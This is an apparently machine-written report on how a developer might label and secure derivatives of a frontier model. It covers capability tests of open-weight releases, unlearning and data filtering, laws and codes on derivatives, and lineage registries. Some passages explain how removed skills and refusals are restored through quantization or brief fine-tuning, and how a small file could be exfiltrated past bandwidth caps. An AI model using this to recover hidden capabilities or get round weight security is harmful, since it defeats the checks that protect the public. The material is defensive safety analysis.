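The training hardly improved the model's hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other ways of improving the model's performance, such as having it choose the best of several next steps, added at most four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which practice at hacking did little to fix.

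OpenAI's threshold was its "High" level, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. No exam measures that directly, so Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3 because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. An internal OpenAI safety group then reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field. Comparing with o3 avoids having to score "meaningful help", but any mistake in the judgement about o3 carries over to gpt-oss.

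OpenAI also considered whether the release would add much to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers had not fine-tuned those other models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what was already available. A general index of ability from the research group Epoch AI also suggests that the release added little. On that index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and a Qwen3 model released eleven days earlier scores 145.8, although the margins of error overlap.

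The main weakness is that the study makes no explicit allowance for missed ability, the g in the formula. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were basic and a well-resourced attacker might do better. Putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text might also have made the model more capable. They also tested a near-final checkpoint rather than the file OpenAI released. The two were probably very similar, but P's developer should test the file it intends to relabel and use a checksum to confirm that it hasn't changed since.

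### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

A developer whose model fails the test could try to remove the dangerous skill. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an upgrade of its open-weight model Kimi K3. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, though nobody had set out to teach it to attack (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The company traced the skill to security material in general training text and to security exercises in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

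Moonshot then measured the effect by testing the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and must make the program run code of the attacker's choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
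| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but took away only about a sixth of the model's gain over Kimi K3. Much of the skill needed to exploit a flaw is ordinary skill at reading and writing code, so a company that wants a strong programming model can't easily leave that skill out.

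The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new networks. Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

Whether 81% justifies publication depends on whether the threshold is fixed or relative. If a developer restricted any model that solved half of these tasks, K3.1 Pro would be restricted with or without the removal. Moonshot used a relative standard. According to Maier, it didn't want open weights to advance the state of the art in AI hacking, and it said the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The model meets that standard, and it also scores below an open model that is already available.

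### Does removal last?

Moonshot's scores are for the two versions as the company trained them, so they don't show how much of the lost skill someone could restore by training the published weights on hacking exercises. A reviewer needs to know this, because a thief or a member of the public would have time to try.

Developers can also try to remove a skill after a model has learned it, by training the model to do badly at that skill and well at everything else. This method, called unlearning, often hides the skill without erasing it. In an early demonstration, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that when the unlearning method also tried to preserve other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits mostly left the knowledge hidden.

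Rounding explains the difference. Unlearning changes each weight only slightly, to avoid damaging other abilities. Suppose it moves a weight from −0.32 to −0.29. With a scale of 0.10, as in the earlier 4-bit example, both values round to −3, so quantization undoes the change. With 8 bits, the scale is about 0.0055 and the stored integers are −58 and −53, so the change survives. *Forgetting That Sticks* still reported the problem in 2026. If P's developer lowered the label on an unlearned copy of P, it would need to test a 4-bit version of that copy too.

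A little retraining can have the same effect. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed defences added after a model's main training and found that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often far fewer. A step is one adjustment of the weights, and a large model's original training takes many thousands.

Distillation can make unlearning harder to reverse. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers suppressed a skill, such as using Korean, in a teacher model and then trained a randomly initialized student on the teacher's outputs. The teacher still had traces of Korean in its weights but almost none in its outputs, so the student had little to learn it from. The student relearned the skill much more slowly than the teacher did.

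The drawback is the amount of computation, since the student went through as many training steps as the original model. A version that needs less computation starts the student as a copy of the teacher, with its weights partly scrambled by random noise. At the strongest noise setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model never trained on the unwanted material, and took 60 to 80% of the computation needed to train such a model. The experiments used small models and mostly simple skills. For a model of P's size, even 60% would be a huge amount of computation.

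The most robust approach is to leave the skill out of training from the start. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on hazardous biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the main training text. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences could withstand.

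There are two reasons for caution about this result. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the original training data, and the attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests could have trained on far more. The models were also weak. The unfiltered one scored about 50% on a four-option multiple-choice exam on hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing facts.

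Filtering also didn't stop the models from using dangerous information placed in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding other defences, but none of the combinations resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with documents.

How thoroughly a developer filters seems to matter a great deal. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology sources when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that cut. Moonshot filtered late, because K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the exploit tasks.

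P's developer can use filtering to build a separate model that deserves a lower label. Filtering can't justify a lower label for P's existing derivatives, because their abilities come from a parent that was already trained on the material. If the developer relies on unlearning instead, it should give the same training to the treated copy and to a model that never had the skill, then compare how quickly they improve. If the treated copy improves much faster, it still had the skill.

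### When the test is wrong

A test can go wrong by keeping a harmless model Restricted or by clearing a dangerous one. The first mistake leaves staff with extra security until somebody tests the model again. The second can be permanent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

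Suppose the developer thinks that wrongly publishing a dangerous model would be R times as costly as needlessly keeping a harmless one secret. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous even though it passed, publishing makes sense only if

p × R < 1 − p, or p < 1 / (R + 1).

If R is 1,000, p has to be below about 0.1%. For the student that scored 30, raising e from 5.2 to about 8.2 points reduces the risk from luck in the choice of questions to 0.1%. It is much harder to be 99.9% sure that the testers found everything the model could do.

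Even expert testers can miss some of a model's abilities. AISI says its results probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to optimise their performance. Elicitation methods also improve while published weights stay available, so someone could get more out of gpt-oss in 2028 than OpenAI could in 2025. The margin for publication therefore has to cover future methods as well as present ones.

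Moving a derivative from Restricted to Internal is easier to reverse than moving it to Public, because the developer can raise the label again and withdraw access, unless someone has already copied the file outside the company. The developer could therefore accept a smaller margin for Internal. It could also publish in stages. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps for about 12 days before it released the weights. It did the same with Kimi K3 in July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American evaluation of that model before its weights were released. A bad result at that stage can still stop the release of the weights.

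Setting a label too low can do serious harm, but that doesn't justify keeping everything Restricted. AISI lists benefits of open weights, including private hosting and some kinds of safety research that need the weights. Inside a company, needlessly high labels can also lead to the routine downgrading that worried Landwehr.

### When public models catch up

A model can also become less worth guarding without any change to its weights. If anyone can download an equally capable model, neither stealing P's derivative nor releasing it gives anyone much new capability.

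In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how quickly this happens. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Using its own index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

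These figures count from the day a closed model went on sale. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If P had existed for six months before its developer sold access to it, and open models took another three months to match it, its abilities would have been out of public reach for nine months.

The gap also varies by skill. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and its rivals when it released the weights on December 1. On DeepSWE, a programming test, K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 61.2, K3.1 Pro 35.7 and Ergo 21.3. A reviewer who lowered a label because open models had caught up in programming could give away a large lead in scientific computing.

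For hacking, AISI estimated in July that the best open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for much of 2025. Barry gives a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's hacking index. The estimated gap also depends on the test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to tests they can see.

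P's developer should therefore fine-tune both the derivative and the best open model, then compare them on a private test of the dangerous skill itself. Fine-tuning only the derivative would make it look more dangerous by comparison, which is the safer mistake. Fine-tuning only the open model would make the derivative look less dangerous.

Comparison has a further weakness when many developers rely on it. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push open models to a dangerous level without any single release making a clear jump. If each developer allows itself to beat the best public model by two points, ten successive releases can raise the public level by 20 points. The EU's code of practice also uses comparison when it exempts models weaker than public ones. P's developer could limit the drift by adding a fixed ceiling. A derivative above the ceiling would stay Restricted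 even if a rival had published something equally dangerous, because another release could still make the skill cheaper to use or easier to find.

A better public model doesn't justify removing P's other marks. It doesn't contain P's exact weights, although those become less valuable as free alternatives improve. It may match P's scores by a different method, so P's design know-how can stay secret until somebody publishes or rediscovers it. A reviewer can't use it to determine whether a derivative still has P's refusals. Private text that P memorised from its training data also remains just as private.

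## What do laws, security standards and company policies say about derivatives?

P's developer isn't entirely free to choose its labels, because laws and codes of practice impose duties on companies that train frontier models. None of these texts sets up secrecy labels, but each needs a rule for whether duties that apply to one model also apply to models made from it. Under some, duties carry over from a parent model to its derivatives. Under others, they depend on the amount of computation used in training or on what the finished model can do.

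Most of these rules only determine which models and companies a law covers. A covered company may have to publish a safety plan or report accidents, but the law may have few requirements for how to store a particular file. Rules on securing weights are rarer and matter more for a label. A derivative that no law covers can still be worth stealing, so a reviewer shouldn't lower its label for that reason alone.

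### California's "covered model derivative"

The most detailed legal definition of a derivative is in a bill that never became law. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, passed both houses in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Its main targets were "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. It also applied to a "covered model derivative", which could be any of these:

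- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy that someone had changed after training by means other than fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software.

Fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million produced a new covered model, and whoever did the fine-tuning became that model's developer.

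Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token. If P's developer trained its trillion weights on 50 trillion tokens, that took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047's threshold for counting a derivative as a new model would be a tenth of that, so training P would still account for about 91% of the total computation behind a derivative just over the threshold.

The bill's security duty came close to the join rule. It required a developer to protect its covered model, and every derivative it controlled, against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to suit the risks of the covered model, so even a weak derivative would have needed security that matched its parent's. The developer also had to be able to shut down all the derivatives it controlled, which would have been very hard without a record of lineage.

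The definition had at least two gaps. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was not a derivative, because it was neither unmodified nor changed by means other than fine-tuning. Almost all fine-tuning costs less than that, including the training that could remove P's refusals. A court might have filled this gap by treating such a copy as a covered model in its own right, since more than 10²⁶ operations had gone into it.

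The definition also left out distillation. Every derivative on the list is a copy of the original, so a student model like P's falls outside it. The bill dealt with distillation only indirectly, by requiring developers to describe how their tests addressed the possibility that someone would use a covered model to create another one.

### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, tried to include distilled models. It defined a frontier model as either a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train, or a model distilled from one of those at a computing cost of more than $5 million. Distillation meant training a smaller model on a larger one, or on its output, to reach similar or equivalent capabilities.

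The clause would not have covered P's student, because training it would cost far less than $5 million. If the student has 10 billion weights, training it on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The Act's main thresholds imply a price of one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, so this training would cost about $60. Having P write the answers would add roughly $2,000. Spending $5 million on the training would take more than 80 trillion tokens.

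The clause also would not have covered a student much weaker than its teacher, regardless of cost. It would not have covered a model distilled from a student either, because it applied only to models distilled directly from one above the main threshold.

New York has since dropped the clause. The governor signed the original Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed both the $100 million threshold and the distillation provision, and the amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces neither. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A distilled model will then count as a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations.

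### Laws that add up computation

After the veto of SB 1047, the California Legislature passed a lighter law, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, which has applied since January 1, 2026. Its main requirements for the most advanced developers include publishing safety frameworks and reporting critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

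SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, the total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications as well as the initial training. New York's amended Act counts in the same way. If C is the total for a model, then

C(derivative) = C(parent) + C(added) ≥ C(parent).

The total can therefore never fall, just as a label can't fall under the join rule. Rounding P's weights to 4 bits doesn't change the total, so the copy is still a frontier model. Repeated fine-tuning can also push a model over the threshold. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations is below it, but four rounds of fine-tuning with 3 × 10²⁴ operations each would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶.

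New York's definition counts the computation that a developer applies to a "preceding foundation model". It doesn't mention a teacher's computation, and P's student started from a small public model. It doesn't mention merging either. P alone is above the threshold, so its average with Q probably is too. But two models of 6 × 10²⁵ operations each would be below the threshold separately, and their merger would be above it only if their totals are added together.

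New York may settle such questions sooner than California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that New York's regulator can make rules on how the law works, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update definitions.

Acquiring a frontier model also doesn't necessarily make the new owner a "frontier developer". New York limits that term to someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10²⁶ threshold. A company that bought P and fine-tuned it for a week probably wouldn't qualify, although the resulting model's total computation would include all of P's.

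New York's Act requires less security than SB 1047 would have. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights, but the Act sets no minimum standard. Each developer also decides when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, and its framework must explain how it makes that decision. Under the Act's clause on weights, theft is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a thief took P's 4-bit copy, that clause wouldn't require a report until somebody was hurt. SB 1047 would have required one as soon as the theft clearly increased the risk of a critical harm.

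### The European Union's one-third threshold

The European Union also uses computation, but to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For P, a third is 10²⁶ operations, more than three times SB 1047's threshold for counting a modified model as new.

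If a company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, for models in the EU's highest risk class. That is 30 times lower than the real figure for P, so an outsider who didn't know how much computation P took would become responsible after using much less computation than one who did.

The threshold doesn't relieve P's developer of any duties, because the guidelines treat a company's later versions of its model as part of the same model's life cycle. Another company could cross the threshold and become responsible for a model even though three quarters of the computation behind that model was used to make P.

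### Securing weights under the EU code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how companies can show that they meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary.

The code bases its main decisions on capability. For each serious risk, a company defines measurable tiers of ability and decides what protections a model needs at each tier. The company must leave a safety margin, partly to allow for abilities that its testers failed to bring out (g in the formula s + e + g < T). Its testers must also be at least as good at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model.

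Commitment 6, which deals with theft, requires a company that signs to protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. This duty has no expiry date, unlike the secrecy of government information. The protection has to hold against insiders and a group of outsiders with the skill of about ten experienced professionals, several months to work and up to €1 million to spend.

For unreleased weights, the listed measures include:

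- a secure register of every device and place that holds a copy
- alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device
- encryption in storage and in transit
- a check at least every six months of which people and software have access.

A company may use other measures that achieve the same aims, and may phase in protection as a model becomes more capable. The register would show P's developer where each copy is, but the code has no provision for recording which parent each file came from.

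A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Under the code's glossary, "model" usually means all the versions that together create the risk, including versions without safeguards, but in comparisons such as this one it means a single version. A derivative such as P's student could therefore be exempt while P is not.

That makes sense for the student but is dangerous for the average of P and Q. If the average works badly, a literal reading of the exemption would let the developer leave it unprotected, even though anyone with Q could use the average to recover P. Samwald and colleagues tell companies to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which should rule out this reading, but an employee who checked the exemption one file at a time could easily make the mistake.

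Publishing one version doesn't free the developer from protecting the others. If the developer released the 4-bit copy, it would no longer have to protect that file. It would still have to protect P, because a model is exempt only if it is inferior to a public one, and P is at least as good as its compressed copy. The exemption is harder to apply to models that are better than the public ones at some skills and worse at others, because it doesn't specify how to compare them.

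### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A separate test in Appendix 2 of the code lets a company skip some evaluation work on a new model by comparing it with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the code came out, or have passed a full risk assessment that the company reported to the EU's AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well, which the code assumes for the company's own models. There must be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

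The new model is then "similarly safe or safer", for one particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
3. The company knows of no difference, for example in architecture, abilities or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

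If the model passes, the company doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk. But Commitment 6 still applies in full, so passing doesn't justify storing the file less carefully.

Suppose P's developer uses P as the reference for its 4-bit copy. The first condition should be easy to meet, but the second could fail by chance even if the copy is exactly as good as P. Each score would be equally likely to come out higher or lower than P's, so the chance that ten independent scores all come out lower is 1 in 1,024. The code allows for this by letting companies disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.

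The third condition is more likely to be a problem, because rounding can weaken a model's refusals. The developer would need to retest those refusals first. A helpful-only copy of P would fail even if its scores matched P's exactly, because it lacks P's safeguards.

The student is harder to judge. It would probably score below P on every benchmark, but it may refuse few of the requests that P refuses. Whether that materially increases the risk depends on how much harm the student could do, so the developer can't tell from benchmark scores alone.

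If the reference model stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. If that happened to P, the developer would have to find every derivative that had relied on P and review it again.

### Export controls on weights

The United States briefly planned to control exports of model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to send abroad the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt.

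A rule like this, with a threshold based on computation, would naturally extend to P's 4-bit copy but would be much less likely to cover a small student with its own weights. Developers never had to work out the details, because the department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The department used export controls in a different way in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare reported in October that the models returned on July 1. The action targeted two specific models, so it gave other developers no general threshold for their own derivatives. P's developer would have to read the wording of any such order to see whether it covered compressed or distilled versions.

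### What the SL5 draft protects

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues also relies on capability, but developers set their own thresholds. It reserves the strictest controls for "covered models", which are frontier models above those thresholds. It has no specific rule for derivatives, so a quantized or merged version of a covered model needs the same controls only if it also passes a threshold.

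The draft's rules for covered models fill part of this gap. Their weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that are each located in a single building complex and run only approved, cryptographically signed code. Fine-tuning or quantizing P requires reading its weights, so that work has to happen inside an enclave, and the new file is created there. The draft also caps outgoing data, so a large file can leave only on encrypted physical media.

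For operations on weights, the draft's two-person rule also requires at least one of the two to belong to the most trusted grade of staff. A derivative gets P's protection until somebody moves it out of the enclave, much like a file on a drive from a classified computer. Lower-risk models may run outside the enclave, so deciding to move a derivative out is like deciding to lower its label.

The cap is the draft's last defence against theft, but it protects small derivatives poorly. Thiergart and colleagues say that it relies on covered models being much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, and that other controls are necessary when they aren't. At 10 megabits per second, the speed at which P would take 18.5 days to copy out, a 20 GB student would take about four and a half hours and P's 4 GB adapter less than one. The cap would therefore do little to delay the theft of a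 student that passed the developer's threshold.

The draft also lists a model's outputs as assets to protect, because an outsider could use them to distil the model. This supports keeping the file of P's saved answers at Restricted. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, to save bandwidth. Removing the reasoning would also keep the most useful training material from anyone trying to distil the model.

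The draft has five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, which an organisation assigns to jobs according to their access to covered models and critical systems. The organisation then rechecks the people in those jobs, every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. In Bell-LaPadula terms, the draft provides clearances for people but no matching labels for models. A developer could label each checkpoint with the lowest SenL that gives someone access to it.

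The draft extends NIST's catalogue of security controls. It adds guidance on several controls for access and information flow but none on AC-16, which covers security labels and how to change them. The omission may not be deliberate, since the first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips.

### Company frameworks

The leading developers' frameworks deal with derivatives mainly by specifying when to retest a model. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for an assessment of incremental updates and distilled models if they show unexpectedly large gains in capability. OpenAI also reassesses an existing model if a change in how it offers the model, such as publishing the weights or allowing fine-tuning, makes the earlier reports out of date.

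Under its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in 2026, a model needed a full assessment if it had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines computation with improvements in training methods.

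These triggers all depend on gains in capability. If a derivative is no more capable than its parent, the parent's assessment can cover it, which is reasonable for P's 4-bit copy as far as capabilities go. But such a trigger would not catch a copy that had lost its refusals while keeping the same abilities, or a broken average of P and Q. Deciding not to retest a derivative is therefore different from deciding to lower its label.

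### The rules applied to P's derivatives

Suppose P took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and is more capable than any open-weight model, and its developer has signed the EU code. Training the support adapter on 100 million tokens of transcripts would take at most about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 1/50,000 of SB 1047's threshold for a new model. Training the student would take even fewer.

The rules based on weights or computation all cover the 4-bit copy, but they don't cover the student, however capable it is. The rules based on capability can cover a dangerous student but, applied literally, would let the developer stop guarding a broken average of P and Q. None of these rules is designed to protect the customers whose transcripts were used to train the adapter, so the developer has to consult privacy law and its own contracts for that.

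| Rule | 4-bit copy | Support adapter, stored without P | Distilled model | Average of P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A derivative, with security to match P's risks | Probably outside, because it isn't a copy of P | Outside, because it isn't a copy of P | Probably a derivative |
| RAISE Act's distillation clause (dropped) | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Outside, because training cost far less than $5 million | Doesn't apply |
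| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | A frontier model | Outside alone, but P with the adapter loaded is a frontier model | Outside | Probably a frontier model, though New York's text doesn't mention merging |
| EU code, Commitment 6 | Must be secured | Unclear alone, but the fused model must be secured | Exempt if weaker than some open-weight model | Exempt on a literal reading if it works badly, but not in light of the code's purpose |
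| EU code, "similarly safe or safer" test with P as reference | Likely to pass if its refusals hold up | Applies to P with the adapter loaded, which needs its own tests | Depends on whether missing safeguards raise the risk | Likely to pass if it works badly |
| SL5 draft | Covered if it passes the developer's threshold, as it almost certainly would | Not covered alone | Covered only if it passes the threshold | Not covered if it works badly |

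## How would a developer track and change labels across thousands of checkpoints?

P's developer could decide the labels of four derivatives in a meeting. A company that writes thousands of checkpoints a month needs software for most of this work, and the software needs a record of what went into each file. The EU code's suggested register leaves out parent checkpoints, so the developer would have to add them.

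### From a new file to a label

The main tool is a registry, a database with one record for each checkpoint. It would work in six steps:

1. An employee starts a job, such as fine-tuning or merging. The system logs every checkpoint and data set that the job opens.
2. When the job writes a new checkpoint, the registry records the file's checksum, its parents, its data and the operation that produced it.
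3. The registry computes a default label, which is the join of the labels of everything in the log, and attaches it before anyone can open the file.
4. Storage servers release the file only to people and programs with clearance for that label, and the company's scheduling software runs it only on suitable machines.
5. Anyone who wants a lower label sends a reviewer a request with evidence.
6. If the company later discovers a problem with a checkpoint, the registry finds all its descendants and raises their labels too.

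The record should state how each parent contributed. P is a parent of its 4-bit copy, its student and a small model whose training text it helped choose, but only the 4-bit copy was made from P's weights. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a "bill of materials" that would cover most of this. It can list base checkpoints, merges, major data sets, and the models that wrote training text, acted as teachers or scored answers during training.

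The log is complete only if the system records every read of the weights. An employee at an interactive prompt could open P, copy some of its weights and save them under another name. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would prevent this by banning interactive coding inside the weight enclaves. If a checkpoint has no log, perhaps because it is older than the registry, the safe default is the highest label until someone explains where it came from. For a download such as Q, a matching checksum would be enough to show its origin.

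The developer should keep the records of deleted checkpoints, since the labels of their descendants still depend on those records. The records also describe how the company builds its models, so the registry that holds them needs a high label.

### Inheritance at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft already offers label inheritance for office documents. Its Purview software lets an organisation put sensitivity labels on files and emails and rank the labels by priority. When Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, writes something new from labelled files, the result inherits their highest-priority label. According to Microsoft, the inherited label replaces a lower-priority one, even one a person chose by hand, but never a higher-priority one. If Copilot can't apply the label, for instance because the destination file is read-only, it doesn't add the text.

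Taking the highest-ranked label is simpler than computing a join, but it can lose information. It keeps only one source's label, so it can't combine the level of one source with the compartment of another.

Copilot also loses some labels. A label on a Teams workspace doesn't pass to the messages inside it, so a summary of messages from a Confidential team has no label. The label on a meeting invitation covers its text but not its date or its list of guests. P's developer could make the same mistake by labelling a folder of checkpoints instead of each file.

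Meta (2025) describes a system closer to what P's developer needs. Policy Zones follows data through Meta's data warehouse and checks tens of millions of data flows a day. Its labels restrict what staff may use data for rather than show how secret it is, but they spread in the same way as secrecy labels. A training job that reads labelled data takes on its label and passes it to the models and temporary files the job writes. A spam filter trained on records of people's messages therefore has the messaging label. Engineers can override the label the system infers for a job, which makes them trusted downgraders to some extent.

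One part of Policy Zones checks whether a flow is allowed and issues a cryptographically signed token. The storage system checks that token when the job requests the data. P's developer could do the same, so that the storage system could check a job's purpose for using P as well as who started the job.

Meta lists label creep among its main challenges and addresses it with a separate step called reclassification, which stops a label from spreading further. Each label has its own rules for reclassification, which may allow it based on differential privacy, for example, or a review by human experts.

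Meta first tried to avoid reclassification by writing detailed rules that covered the exceptions, but engineers found it very hard to work out why the system had blocked them. It now uses plain labels with no hierarchy and handles most exceptions through reclassification. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, still lists managing reclassification as a challenge. Meta gives no figures for how many requests reviewers receive or refuse. Its experience shows that a large company can run label inheritance, but it doesn't establish that the people who lower labels do it well.

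### When people fill in the record themselves

Hugging Face has a form of registry, but it doesn't make a model inherit its parents' licences. According to Hugging Face, an uploader can name one base model, or several for a merge, and the site infers how the new model is related to them if the uploader doesn't specify it.

Many uploaders leave the parent blank. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent. The site had 2.9 million model repositories by July 2026, so if that share still held, over 1.7 million would have no documented parent.

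Even where the parent is known, the licence often changes. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between a parent and a child and found that the licence differed in 14.98% of them. They then ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes. The order starts with Google's Gemma licence and several of Meta's Llama licences, which restrict use, and ends with permissive licences and "copyleft" ones, which require derivatives to stay open. Of all the individual changes, 84% went from an earlier licence in this order to a later one, and this was the more common direction for 132 of the 140 pairs of licences they compared.

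Gemma's licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same agreement. When derivatives change that licence, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has that condition. Some of these changes probably break the parent's terms, but the study doesn't count how many. The 84% figure also isn't the share of changes that loosened a licence, because the licences aren't ordered strictly by permissiveness. MIT, a very permissive licence, comes before some that forbid commercial use.

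Most uploaders kept the parent's licence. But if 15% of licences changed in each generation, independently and without changing back, only 44% of models would still have the original licence after five generations. Model cards, the pages that describe models, also get shorter, with a child's card about half as long as its parent's on average. Employees have stronger reasons than hobbyists to be careful, but they also have a reason to choose lower labels, which make their work easier. The registry should therefore fill in the parents and the default label automatically.

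### Can the weights reveal a missing parent?

The developer can check the registry by comparing the models' weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) describes a test of whether two models started from separate sets of random weights. The units in many of a model's layers could be in any order without changing its output, and their actual order depends on the random starting weights. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are related, a unit usually pairs with the one in the same position. If they aren't, the pairing is random, so the developer can calculate exactly how likely a given match would be by chance.

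A test for whether two models are related was run on all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same architecture, and it found all 69 related pairs. One of the models it matched had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number originally used to train its parent. Because the test's probabilities are exact, the developer can choose the rate of false alarms. At one in a million, comparing 3,000 new checkpoints with 1,000 older ones would produce about three false matches.

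Someone could defeat this test by copying a model and shuffling its units. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that works despite shuffling and on models of different sizes. It identified which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had become the layers of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. It doesn't give exact probabilities, although in practice its results behaved as if it did.

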